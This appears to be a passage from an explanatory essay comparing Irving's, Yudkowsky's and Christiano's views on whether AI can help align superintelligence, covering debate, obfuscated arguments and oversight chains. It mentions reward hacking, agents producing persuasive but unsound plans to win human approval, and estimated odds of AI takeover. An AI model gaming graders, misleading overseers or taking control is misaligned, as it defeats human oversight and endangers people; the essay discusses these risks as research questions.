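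Debate has a similar problem. According to Irving, current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of debate, whereas people can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points. Experiments with short debates therefore provide little evidence about how superintelligent debaters would behave. He also expects obfuscated arguments to threaten debate, amplification, and methods in which a model criticizes its own work.

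Irving proposes studying the future case with theory. Researchers can write a mathematical model of a very capable but limited AI, prove which training methods fail in it and which succeed, and then test the difference in small experiments. AI may speed up this work because computers can check proofs. The methods that work may be slower than the ones companies use now. Irving thinks developers could accept a method two to ten times slower during a temporary pause, but could hardly do so while racing each other. He also thinks the right time to slow down has already come.

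Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. In a debate with Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, he began by calling the alignment of superintelligence "beyond the reach of current human institutions" (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). The two had agreed to show by the height of a raised hand how strongly they disagreed with each other's statements, and Irving indicated strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky's main argument against letting AI solve alignment appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. They argue that an AI of merely human ability could not work out how to align a superintelligence, since people haven't managed it either. An AI that could do so would have to surpass the best human minds, and in their view nobody should build or trust such an AI before solving alignment. The chain of overseers therefore needs a link that is capable enough to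 solve alignment but weak enough to be safe, and they think no such link exists.

The argument is weaker if the work doesn't require one exceptional mind. Many AI agents, each about as able as a good researcher and reliable over long projects, might together make progress that people alone have been too few or too slow to make. This is the 2018 dispute over whether hard thinking can be divided among limited workers. AI systems have since proved famous theorems, so a lack of ability looks like a smaller obstacle than it did then. But no program can check a plan to align a superintelligence the way a proof checker checks a proof. If people can't distinguish a sound plan from a persuasive one, training agents to produce plans that people approve of will run into the problem that Wen, Zhong and colleagues found with wrong answers.

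Christiano's view lies between the two. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes it in the introduction to a November interview. Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while rapidly improving AI.

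A few generations may not be much time. Christiano told Patel there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and considerably higher if developers skip precautions that would slow them down.

The overall odds of success can be good even if each approach's odds are low. Resolution spreads its work over six research areas, from learning theory to philosophy, and Irving does not expect all of them to succeed. If three approaches each have a 40% chance of working and their failures are independent, at least one works 78% of the time. If a shared obstacle makes all three succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 40%. Obfuscated arguments may be such an obstacle.
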